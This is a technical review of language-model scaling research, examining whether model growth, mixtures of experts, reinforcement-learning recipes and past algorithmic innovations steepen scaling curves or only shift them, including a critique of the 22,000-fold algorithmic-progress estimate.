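The boundary operator steepens the curve by itself. Growth steepens it further, since the advantage of the grown untied model over the one with two fixed passes rises from 1.09 to 1.16. Untying the weights and using a deeper shape each help by about the same factor at both budgets, so they affect only the constant factor.

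The fitted exponents are 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the grown untied model, a difference of 5%. The multiplier should then grow by a factor of about 1.24 over two orders of magnitude, according to the formula for unequal exponents. The measured multiplier grew from 1.30 to 1.55, a factor of 1.19.

### Could tuning explain the difference?

Each architecture had its own search for the best settings on a small model, its own ratio of tokens to parameters and its own rule for lowering the learning rate as models grow. The best ratio was about 5 tokens per stored parameter for the standard transformer, 6 with the boundary operator and 7 or 8 with growth. Chen and colleagues fitted the loss floor on the standard transformer and used it for every variant, which avoids the instability seen in the optimizer studies when floors were fitted separately. The multipliers in the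 table don't depend on the floor, because they come from interpolating between measured losses.

The separate searches were necessary. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with the standard transformer's settings, its loss at the 8-block size rose by 0.0078 nats and its advantage no longer grew with scale. Earlier studies that reused a baseline's settings could have missed an exponent improvement for the same reason.

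As with optimizers, a badly scaled baseline would exaggerate the improvement. The standard transformer needs its learning rate to fall faster with model size than the other variants do, so when the learning rate was the same for all sizes, the new architectures improved relative to it even faster as size increased.

An error of this kind would have to be fairly large to explain the main result. The rise from 1.30 to 1.55 corresponds to a loss difference of roughly 0.02 nats at the largest size, estimated from the published losses. In a 330-million-parameter standard transformer, doubling or halving the learning rate raised the loss by an average of 0.015 to 0.019 nats. So the learning rate of the largest standard models would have to be off by about a factor of two, while the grown models' rate stayed close to its best value. This can't be ruled out, because Chen and colleagues fitted the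 rule on models of about 210 to 330 million parameters and applied it up to 1.8 billion. A check at the largest size, like the one Qiu and colleagues made for optimizers, would settle it.

### The 7.4-billion-parameter run

To test the fit, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a more educational selection of web text. The exponents were 0.1095 for the standard transformer and 0.1146 for the grown model, nearly the same gap as before. They then grew a model from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Training used 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit, and the model's loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast.

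The run shows that growth still works well at this size, but it's weaker evidence for a higher exponent. By the same kind of rough estimate, the grown model's predicted loss would be only about 0.01 to 0.02 nats higher if it had the standard transformer's exponent, a difference smaller than the forecast's error.

Chen and colleagues also trained only the grown model at this budget. They got their multiplier of 1.8 by comparing two fitted curves, and a standard transformer might have done better than forecast too. Their projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP relies on extending the same curves by almost four more orders of magnitude.

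The paper compares its grown model with GPT-3 13B, which OpenAI published in 2020. The grown model scored 0.3865 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks. GPT-3 13B, which used about 19 times as much training compute, scored 0.3852. But the two models trained on different data, and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative rather than controlled.

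Their own curves suggest that a standard transformer with the same data and a modern recipe would need 2.5 to 3.5 times the grown model's compute to reach the CORE scores of various GPT-3 models. The architecture would account for that part of the factor, leaving a factor of roughly 5 to 8 for better data, a better optimizer and other changes since 2020.

### Why depth might matter

Chen and colleagues suggest that standard transformers waste a growing share of their depth. Some late blocks barely change the prediction, and early in training a deep network may not yet be able to use all its blocks. If both kinds of waste grow with depth, and compute-optimal models get deeper as budgets rise, removing the waste would save a growing fraction of compute.

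One experiment tested this explanation directly by keeping the depth at 11 blocks and making the models only wider. The boundary operator's advantage then became constant. In another test, a prediction was decoded after every block to find the depth at which it came close to the final one. At 10^20 FLOP, this happened after 20 blocks in a deep standard transformer, 24 in a model with the same number of blocks plus the operator, and 36 in the grown model. This measure can't detect useless blocks in the middle of the network, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

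Depth also affected Muon's advantage over Adam, which was constant when models became only wider but shrank when they became deeper as well. A constant speed-up measured by varying only width may therefore not hold when depth grows too, as it usually does. Depth can't explain the decline in the 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues, however, because all the models there had 32 layers.

The best number of passes through the tied core changes when data is scarce. On fresh text, one or two passes were best at every compute budget. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens ten times, the best number rose from about one to about seven as compute increased. Adding passes matched the best loss of larger models, whose weight decay was tuned at each size, with 2.2 times less compute. Extra passes add depth without adding weights that can memorize the repeated text.

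### Mixtures of experts: from fading to growing gains

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some feed-forward layers with many alternative versions, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. This allows the model to have many more parameters with little extra computation per token. An ordinary transformer, in which every token uses every parameter, is called dense.

In the first large study of how these models scale, the advantage faded with size. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and fitted the loss with

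log L = a·log N + b·log n + c·log N·log n + d,

where N is the number of parameters each token uses and n is the number of experts, adjusted for saturation. Raising log n by one changes log L by b + c·log N. The coefficient b is negative, so experts help, but c is positive, so they help less in larger models. At log N = −b/c the benefit is gone. The slope in log N is a + c·log n, which means that adding experts lowers the constant factor but also makes the curve flatter.

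All these models trained on the same 130 billion tokens. With 512 experts and one expert per token, each expert received about 250 million tokens on average, regardless of its size. Larger experts were therefore increasingly short of data for their size.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the number of training tokens and the size of the experts. Their models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and were trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They estimate that a dense transformer needs 20 times the compute to match a compute-optimal mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times at 10^25 FLOP.

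Their fitted exponents help explain the disagreement with Clark and colleagues. The last column follows from γ = αβ/(α+β).

| Architecture | Parameters, α | Tokens, β | Floor, E | Compute, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.47 | 0.0632 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.47 | 0.0645 |

The mixture of experts has a lower parameter exponent and a higher token exponent than dense models. On a fixed dataset only the parameter exponent matters, so dense models catch up as they grow, as they did in the earlier study. When the data grows too, the higher token exponent outweighs the lower parameter exponent.

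The compute exponent is only 2% higher, though, which would raise the multiplier by about 26% over five orders of magnitude. The reported doubling must come partly from the size of the experts, which Krajewski and colleagues choose anew for each budget, and from the cost of routing, which they count separately. In their formula, the parameter term is

(g/G^0.58 + a)/N^α,

where G is how many times smaller each expert is than a standard feed-forward layer. With g = 2.1 and a = 18.1, splitting the experts ever more finely lowers the coefficient from 20.2 toward 18.1 and no further. A developer who splits them more finely at each budget would see a steeper curve for a while, but in the long run the gain is a constant factor.

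The evidence for the growth is also weak. The fit's typical error is 0.015 nats, far too large to establish a 2% difference in exponents. The figure for 10^25 FLOP is an extrapolation by roughly five orders of magnitude.

### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison using over 300 models. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data change with compute, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Their formulas give the mixture of experts about 1.5 times as many training tokens as the dense model at 10^20 FLOP, and about 1.8 times as many at 10^22. A fixed dataset would therefore put mixtures of experts at a growing disadvantage as compute increases, and Tian and colleagues explain the earlier negative result this way.

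In their main experiments, which used 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the compute multiplier over dense models rose with the budget for every mixture of experts they tried. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the fitted law implies that the multiplier grows roughly as C^0.1, or by a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. That would make the compute exponent about 10% higher than the dense model's, compared with the 2% implied by the 2024 fit.

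The law predicted a multiplier above 7 at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, Tian and colleagues trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model therefore used about seven times the compute, yet the final losses were within about 0.01 nats of each other. The fitted growth rate implies a multiplier of about 5 at the top of the original range, so a result near 7 is some evidence that the advantage kept growing. But this was a single pair of runs, and both models used the same amount of data rather than the best amount for each.

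The advantage also varied by task. The mixture of experts averaged 45.5% across the benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for the dense model, but on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7% and the dense model scored 48.0%.

A multiplier measured in operations leaves out the memory needed to hold all the experts. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) includes memory as a constraint and argues that mixtures of experts can still be a better choice than dense models. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most studies vary the experts but keep the attention and dense layers fixed, so there may be better mixtures of experts at each budget than the ones tested. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to identify conditions under which adding experts mainly changes constants rather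 than exponents.

In experiments since 2024, the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models grows when both have enough data, but how fast it grows varies between experiments. A concurrent study cited by Chen and colleagues also found growing gains for mixtures of experts with repeated passes, though its data and architecture are proprietary.

### A saturating curve for reinforcement learning

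After pretraining, developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Performance is usually measured by the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so a falling power law, as used for loss, is not the natural way to describe it.

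Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out math problems and fitted it with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R0 is the starting pass rate and Rmax is the ceiling, which the paper calls A. The midpoint Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. Well past the midpoint, the curve simplifies to

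Rmax − R ≈ (Rmax − R0)·Cmid^B·C^(−B).

This has the same form as the reducible loss. The ceiling corresponds to the floor E, the steepness B to the scaling exponent γ, and (Rmax − R0)·Cmid^B to the constant factor.

The compute multiplier works in the same way, too. Suppose two recipes have the same R0 and Rmax. If they also have the same B, the multiplier is the ratio of their midpoints at every pass rate, so moving the midpoint is a pure change of intercept. If B differs, the multiplier of recipe 1 over recipe 0 is

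M = (Cmid0/Cmid1)·(C1/Cmid1)^((B1−B0)/B0),

which grows with compute when B1 is larger than B0. If recipe 1 has the higher ceiling, the multiplier eventually becomes infinite, as with a lower loss floor.

A reinforcement-learning curve follows one model through a single run, whereas γ is measured across separate pretraining runs in which model size and data both grow. B is therefore closer to the step exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured at fixed model size, so a higher B does not show that the recipe improves faster as models get larger.

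### Recipes that raise the ceiling

In the largest run of Khatri and colleagues, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the steepness B was about 1.7 and the pass-rate ceiling was about 0.645. With that B, once training is well past the midpoint, ten times the compute removes 98% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, compared with 11 to 34% in pretraining. A better slope or midpoint soon makes little difference to the pass rate, so the ceiling largely determines the pass rate a long run can reach.

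Calculating the last layer's outputs in higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, had much higher ceilings than the widely used DAPO. Larger batches and longer solutions slowed training at first but raised the ceiling, so a short comparison would have favored the settings with the lower ceiling. Letting the model generate new solutions while training continues, instead of alternating between the two, hardly changed the ceiling but made training much more efficient. Part of that gain came from reducing the time processors sat idle, which counts as a gain because Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours rather than operations.

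Whether a change raises the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings differed by no more than about 0.02, the margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs. Even the higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped a larger mixture of experts. Undoing a choice mostly changed efficiency. Replacing CISPO with DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

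Taken literally, this gap in B would increase CISPO's multiplier by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. But B is hard to measure. For the 100,000-hour run, it was 1.70 when Khatri and colleagues fitted part of the first half and 1.56 when they fitted the whole run. That change of 0.14 is more than half the gap in B between the two loss functions.

The fitted ceiling also depends on the formula. An ordinary power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when fitted to data from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times and correctly predicted the second half of the run. This is a better test than most pretraining fits have passed, but the prediction covers only a doubling of compute.

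### What shorter runs can tell

Most reinforcement-learning runs end before the curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolations to up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

A straight line can't separate the ceiling from the steepness. Near the midpoint, the S-shaped curve rises at a rate of

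(Rmax − R0)·B/4

per unit of ln C. A recipe with a 20% larger eventual gain and one with a 20% higher B therefore have the same slope there. In the first case the extra gain is permanent, while in the second the model only reaches the old ceiling sooner.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) proposes that, in general, data, the quality of the answer checker, context length and architecture can raise the ceiling, while the loss function and numerical precision mainly affect efficiency. Khatri and colleagues' first experiments contradict the second part of this, because changes to the loss function and to numerical precision both raised the ceiling substantially. Their later experiments with the full recipe fit the proposal better. An unstable recipe may level off early for reasons that have little to do with what the model could learn, and fixing the instability then looks like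 raising the ceiling.

The starting model also affects the reinforcement-learning curve. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger mixture of experts had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter dense model and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measures compute in operations and fits straight lines to runs that have not yet leveled off. In these fits, the pretraining loss predicts the pass rate at a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, and the number of pretraining tokens predicts how much the pass rate rises with each tenfold increase in that compute. A pretraining recipe that changes only the constant factor in the loss could therefore change the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve if the developer uses the saved compute to train on more tokens.

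## Scale-dependent innovations in estimates of past algorithmic progress

The experiments described so far compare methods trained side by side. Forecasters also want to know how much algorithms have improved over the years, and the best-known estimate is a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency in about a decade. If better algorithms only changed the constant factor, a small developer would have gained as much as a large one. More recent work suggests that most of the gain exists only in large training runs and comes from two changes: the switch from recurrent networks to the Transformer, and a correction to how developers split compute between model size and data.

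### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Just under half were Transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks. All had a reported score on one of three standard test sets, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from newspaper text. Ho and colleagues then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which both terms also shrink with the calendar:

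L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b·t).

Here t is the publication date in years, and the preferred version has no floor. One year changes the first term as much as multiplying the parameter count N by e^(a/α), and the second as much as multiplying the token count D by e^(b/β). Since compute is proportional to N·D, effective compute grows at a rate of a/α + b/β per year.

The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The rate is then 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year, so the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own, but their combined effect does.

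Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the factor of 22,000, though later papers usually quote it for 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. The estimate is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times per year, which matches the interval above.

Ho and colleagues cautioned that no pair of models in their data shows the total gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. They also warned that some innovations may help only at large scale, and that older architectures can be more efficient than Transformers in small models.

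In their formula, better algorithms can lower the loss curve but not steepen it. They also tried three versions in which the exponents could differ or change over time, and these fitted nearly as well, typically with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.91 for the preferred version. The published results therefore can't show whether progress lowered the curve or steepened it.

### How growing compute can look like better algorithms

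Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Suppose that every developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, that no one improves anything afterward, and that training compute grows by a factor of G each year. If the Transformer's exponent is γ1, the loss falls by a factor of G^(−γ1) per year. But the regression has to fit the LSTMs with the same slope, so it settles on a lower exponent γ and expects a decline of only G^(−γ). It assigns the rest to the calendar. Converted into compute, this appears as algorithmic progress by a factor of

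G^((γ1−γ)/γ)

per year, in a period without a single new idea.

Steven Byrnes describes the same effect in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026. If Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 models and 10·N times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models, the method shows an extra tenfold improvement between those years. One commenter objected that the data after 2018 include models of different sizes from different years, so a regression should reveal whether a 2022 model is no better than a 2019 model with the same compute. The objection is right in principle, but compute and publication date rise together so closely in this dataset that the fit has little information for separating their effects, and the shared exponents make separating them harder.

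Scale dependence would also change the interpretation of two other results from Ho and colleagues. They found that progress was, if anything, slightly faster after the Transformer appeared, and took this as evidence against the idea that the Transformer was the pivotal innovation and later advances mattered less. But a Transformer advantage that grows with compute would produce the same pattern. They also estimated the Transformer's contribution at 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), but they modeled it as a constant percentage reduction in loss, which allows almost no growth in the advantage with scale. The calendar terms would have absorbed any such growth.

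Another weakness of the calendar terms, as *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out, is that they treat all developers in a given year as equally good. But some have better algorithms than others, and developers choose their budgets after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller tests. If developers with better algorithms use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data and understates algorithmic progress; if they use less, it overstates progress. In a simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% per year, the regression estimated 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

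To roughly estimate the bias, Whitfill compares the token exponent from controlled experiments, about 0.37, with the 0.040 that Ho and colleagues found. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold, a figure Whitfill calls a first pass. But the two exponents aren't directly comparable, because the controlled experiments fit a loss floor and Ho and colleagues' preferred regression doesn't. Omitting the floor by itself lowers the exponent. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added a floor, though they say they can't estimate it well from their data.

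His premise does seem correct. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61× because of developer-specific technology. It attributes only a 7.5× gain to algorithmic improvements that developers share, while frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

### Small gains in small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000× efficiency gain by experiment. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

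| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD with high momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Standard layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Earlier schedules | below 1.05 |

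The gains from individual changes don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7×, while the measured gain is 7.9×.

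Their explanation is that the parts of each design suit one another, so a single old part in a new model does more harm than a complete set of old parts. Multiplying the speed-ups from a list of papers therefore overestimates the total. The individual figures are also often too high, since Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later comparisons do.

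Some innovations were too hard to test in such small models. Other papers estimate their gains at 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×. The remaining factor of almost 300 would have to come from innovations that nobody has listed, from errors in the regression, or from gains that grow with scale.

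### A lower exponent for LSTMs

To test for gains that grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained eight sizes each of LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers on web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and the Transformers had up to 29 million. The researchers subtracted a common floor of 1.9 nats from the loss and fitted a power law in compute to the best results.

| Architecture | Compute exponent, γ |
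|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, and so do Transformers trained with SGD and with Adam. The LSTM's exponent is about a quarter lower. Hestness and colleagues had found nearly equal exponents for language models, but all of those models were recurrent networks.

Given the exponents of the LSTM (0.067) and the retro Transformer (0.089), the multiplier grows as the Transformer's compute to the power (0.089 − 0.067)/0.067 = 0.33, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The retro Transformer is about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP (7.9/1.33) and would be about 1,300 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute frontier of 2023.

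They divide this gain into 352× for switching from LSTMs to Transformers and 3.7× for later correcting how compute is split between parameters and data. All other innovations contribute another factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixtures of experts. The total is 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, which some later works still cite.

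The total of 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller than the regression's estimate of 22,000×, but the regression is far too uncertain for this gap to matter. Nine years of progress would amount to about 190× at one end of its interval for the halving time and 17 million× at the other. The total is therefore consistent with the regression, as almost any total in the hundreds or above would be. The difference in exponents is stronger evidence for scale dependence.

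*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the regression's rate of 0.99 per year with a rate of 0.09 for the part of progress that doesn't depend on scale, which is a gain of about 9% per year. It uses the first version of the paper, but the scale-independent factor is 2.6 in both versions. The 9% figure understates what a small developer gained, because the Transformer was already 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest experiments. Including that factor brings progress at 10^15 FLOP to about 16× in eleven years, or 28% per year, which is still far below the regression's 2.6× per year.

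Treating the two Transformers as equal may also hide some growth. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the modern version's advantage would double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. The main result of Chen and colleagues' work on model growth is a gap of about the same relative size, but they found it after much more careful tuning. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, a gap this small could easily be noise.

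### Why the correction to Kaplan's rule gains more at larger budgets

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, with N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best split is N ∝ C^0.51 and D ∝ C^0.49. Both rules apply to the same architecture, optimizer and data, so switching to the second changes only how compute is divided between model size and the amount of training data. The same law predicts the benefit of switching without any training runs.

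With the refitted parameter exponent α = 0.348 and token exponent β = 0.366, Kaplan's rule turns the reducible loss into

P·C^(−0.25) + Q·C^(−0.10),

where P and Q are constants. The best split gives a single power, C^(−0.178). Under Kaplan's rule, the parameter term falls faster than it needs to, while the token term falls too slowly and eventually dominates. The sum of two different powers isn't a straight line on log-log axes, so no single exponent describes it.

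At one particular budget, C*, the two rules happen to choose the same model size, and the correction gains nothing. At a larger budget, Kaplan's model is too large by some factor e^δ and its dataset too small by the same factor, where

δ = (0.73 − 0.51)·ln(C/C*).

At the best split, the parameter and token penalties stand in the ratio β to α. Kaplan's rule multiplies the first by e^(−αδ) and the second by e^(βδ), so its reducible loss exceeds the best possible by a factor of

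R = (β·e^(−αδ) + α·e^(βδ))/(α + β),

and the compute multiplier of the correction is M = R^(1/γ). For small δ, the linear terms in R cancel, because a small step away from an optimum costs almost nothing. What remains is

M ≈ e^((α+β)·δ²/2).

The logarithm of the multiplier thus grows with the square of the logarithm of compute. If the exponents differed, it would grow in direct proportion. The full formula gives these values:

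| Budget relative to C* | Multiplier | Growth over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The growth per tenfold increase in compute approaches a limit of about 2.8 at much larger budgets, where the token term accounts for nearly all of what remains under Kaplan's rule. The correction acts like a change of exponent only at those budgets. Below C*, Kaplan's rule makes models too small, and the multiplier rises again as compute falls. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the calculation, the gap between the two rules also narrows and then widens as compute grows, and it stays below 10× for most budgets from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues earlier calculated a gain of 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

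Developers did train large models on too few tokens. GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM about 1.4, compared with the 20 that became standard after Chinchilla. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it had done little harm in smaller runs and because finding it required a series of expensive ones.

### Progress compared with what?

Effective compute is physical compute times an algorithm's efficiency multiplier over a reference algorithm. When this multiplier depends on scale, the choice of reference can determine whether we measure any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained at the compute frontier of its year. That frontier has grown by about 4.2× annually. The models' efficiency improves by 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense Transformers, because every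 model in the series has the same 2× advantage over a dense Transformer.

The formula for the regression's error gives nearly the same figure. With G = 4.2 and the exponents of the LSTM and the retro Transformer, the apparent gain is 4.2^0.33, or about 1.6× per year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how someone who measures from an old algorithm mistakes one innovation's growing lead for a series of new innovations.

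Both figures are correct, but they measure progress against different baselines. A developer still using LSTMs would fall further behind the frontier at a rate of 63% a year. A developer already using Transformers gains from their lead over LSTMs only by buying more compute, so progress against that baseline is zero. The zero also assumes that mixtures of experts have a constant advantage, but experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest that this advantage grows with compute. If so, there would be some yearly progress against dense Transformers as well, but it too would come from scaling up an existing idea.

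*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were scaling up, not because algorithms have to favor large runs. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups do to some extent.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Nobody has run the comparison behind the 352× figure. An LSTM would need more than 10^24 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, even if the Transformer followed Kaplan's rule, and the LSTM's curve might flatten long before that. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run used less than 10^17 FLOP. The first version of the paper fit only results from 10^16 FLOP upward, so it estimated the LSTM's exponent from less than one order of magnitude of compute.

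A small error in this exponent greatly changes the total. If the exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, with the same gap at 10^15 FLOP, the multiplier at the 2023 frontier would be about 4.5 times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives a range from 485× to 35,860×. Even the lower figure is several times the 76× found at small scale, so the multiplier still depends on scale in this analysis, although how strongly is uncertain.

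The LSTMs may also have been tuned less well than the Transformers. The LSTMs' settings came mostly from a 2017 study of networks with about 10 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate as the models grew. All the LSTMs had a single layer, while the Transformers became deeper as they became wider. They did find that two-layer LSTMs were worse than single-layer ones at both the smallest and largest sizes, and they switched off dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training), which improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas hundreds of researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap or change the exponent.

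SGD shows that poor settings can make a method look worse than it is. It trained Transformers very badly with batches of more than 128 sequences, and for years researchers considered it unsuitable for them. With a batch of 64 and high momentum, it came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW. If the LSTM's best settings change with model size in a way nobody has looked for, part of its low exponent is a tuning error, just as Muon's speed-up shrinks with size when its settings are scaled badly.

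The experiments probably understate the Transformer's advantage in one respect, because they use sequences of only 128 tokens. That advantage tends to be larger with long contexts, where an LSTM has to store everything it has read in a fixed-size memory. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, which independently supports the ordering. The LSTM's lower exponent is therefore fairly believable, but the 352× multiplier is much less so.

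### The response from Epoch AI and the forum

Anson Ho, first author of the original estimate, responded in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. He largely accepts the argument, writing that nearly all earlier estimates were misleading because they credited a stream of new algorithms with gains that came from scaling up a few old ones or from better data. But he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, especially one that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude and includes no experiments on data or post-training (the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning).

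Ho also argues that scale dependence can't explain the preceding year's improvement in models, because training compute hadn't grown much. He considers better data the more likely source. His best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, while the revised total of 3,360× corresponds to only 2.1× per year. These figures don't directly conflict, because they cover different periods and stages of training.

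Byrnes goes further than Ho in discounting new algorithms. He puts the gains from architectures, optimizers and similar changes since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at less than 10×, or about 30% per year. He says he is not an expert, and several commenters thought the figure too low. One listed more than a dozen innovations in recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the paper's experiments had left out, including Muon and more finely divided experts. One of the paper's authors replied that these fall outside its period, which ends in mid-2023. That answers the objection as far as the 22,000× is concerned, but it also means the paper provides little evidence about progress since then. Another commenter argued that experiments on models this small could miss many gains entirely.

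A commenter in the discussion also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute used by two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. The commenter took this as evidence of a large algorithmic advantage, while Byrnes pointed to Gopher's training data, which had about twenty times as much text from books. The models differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right, but under either one, a regression that makes efficiency depend only on the date would get this comparison wrong.

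### Better data or better models?

Ho and colleagues' regression can't separate better data from better use of the same data, since both lower the loss for a given number of tokens. An experiment from September 2026 separated them. The researchers chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each of seven stages between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and searched for the best model size at each budget. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

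At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0 (about 51% per year), and six years of better model recipes to multiplying it by 3.7 (about 24% per year). All the recipes were Transformers, so these gains don't include the switch from LSTMs.

When both improved together, the gain was about 57% per year, or 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so these gains don't multiply either. The researchers consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the effects on scores can add up even when the compute savings overlap.

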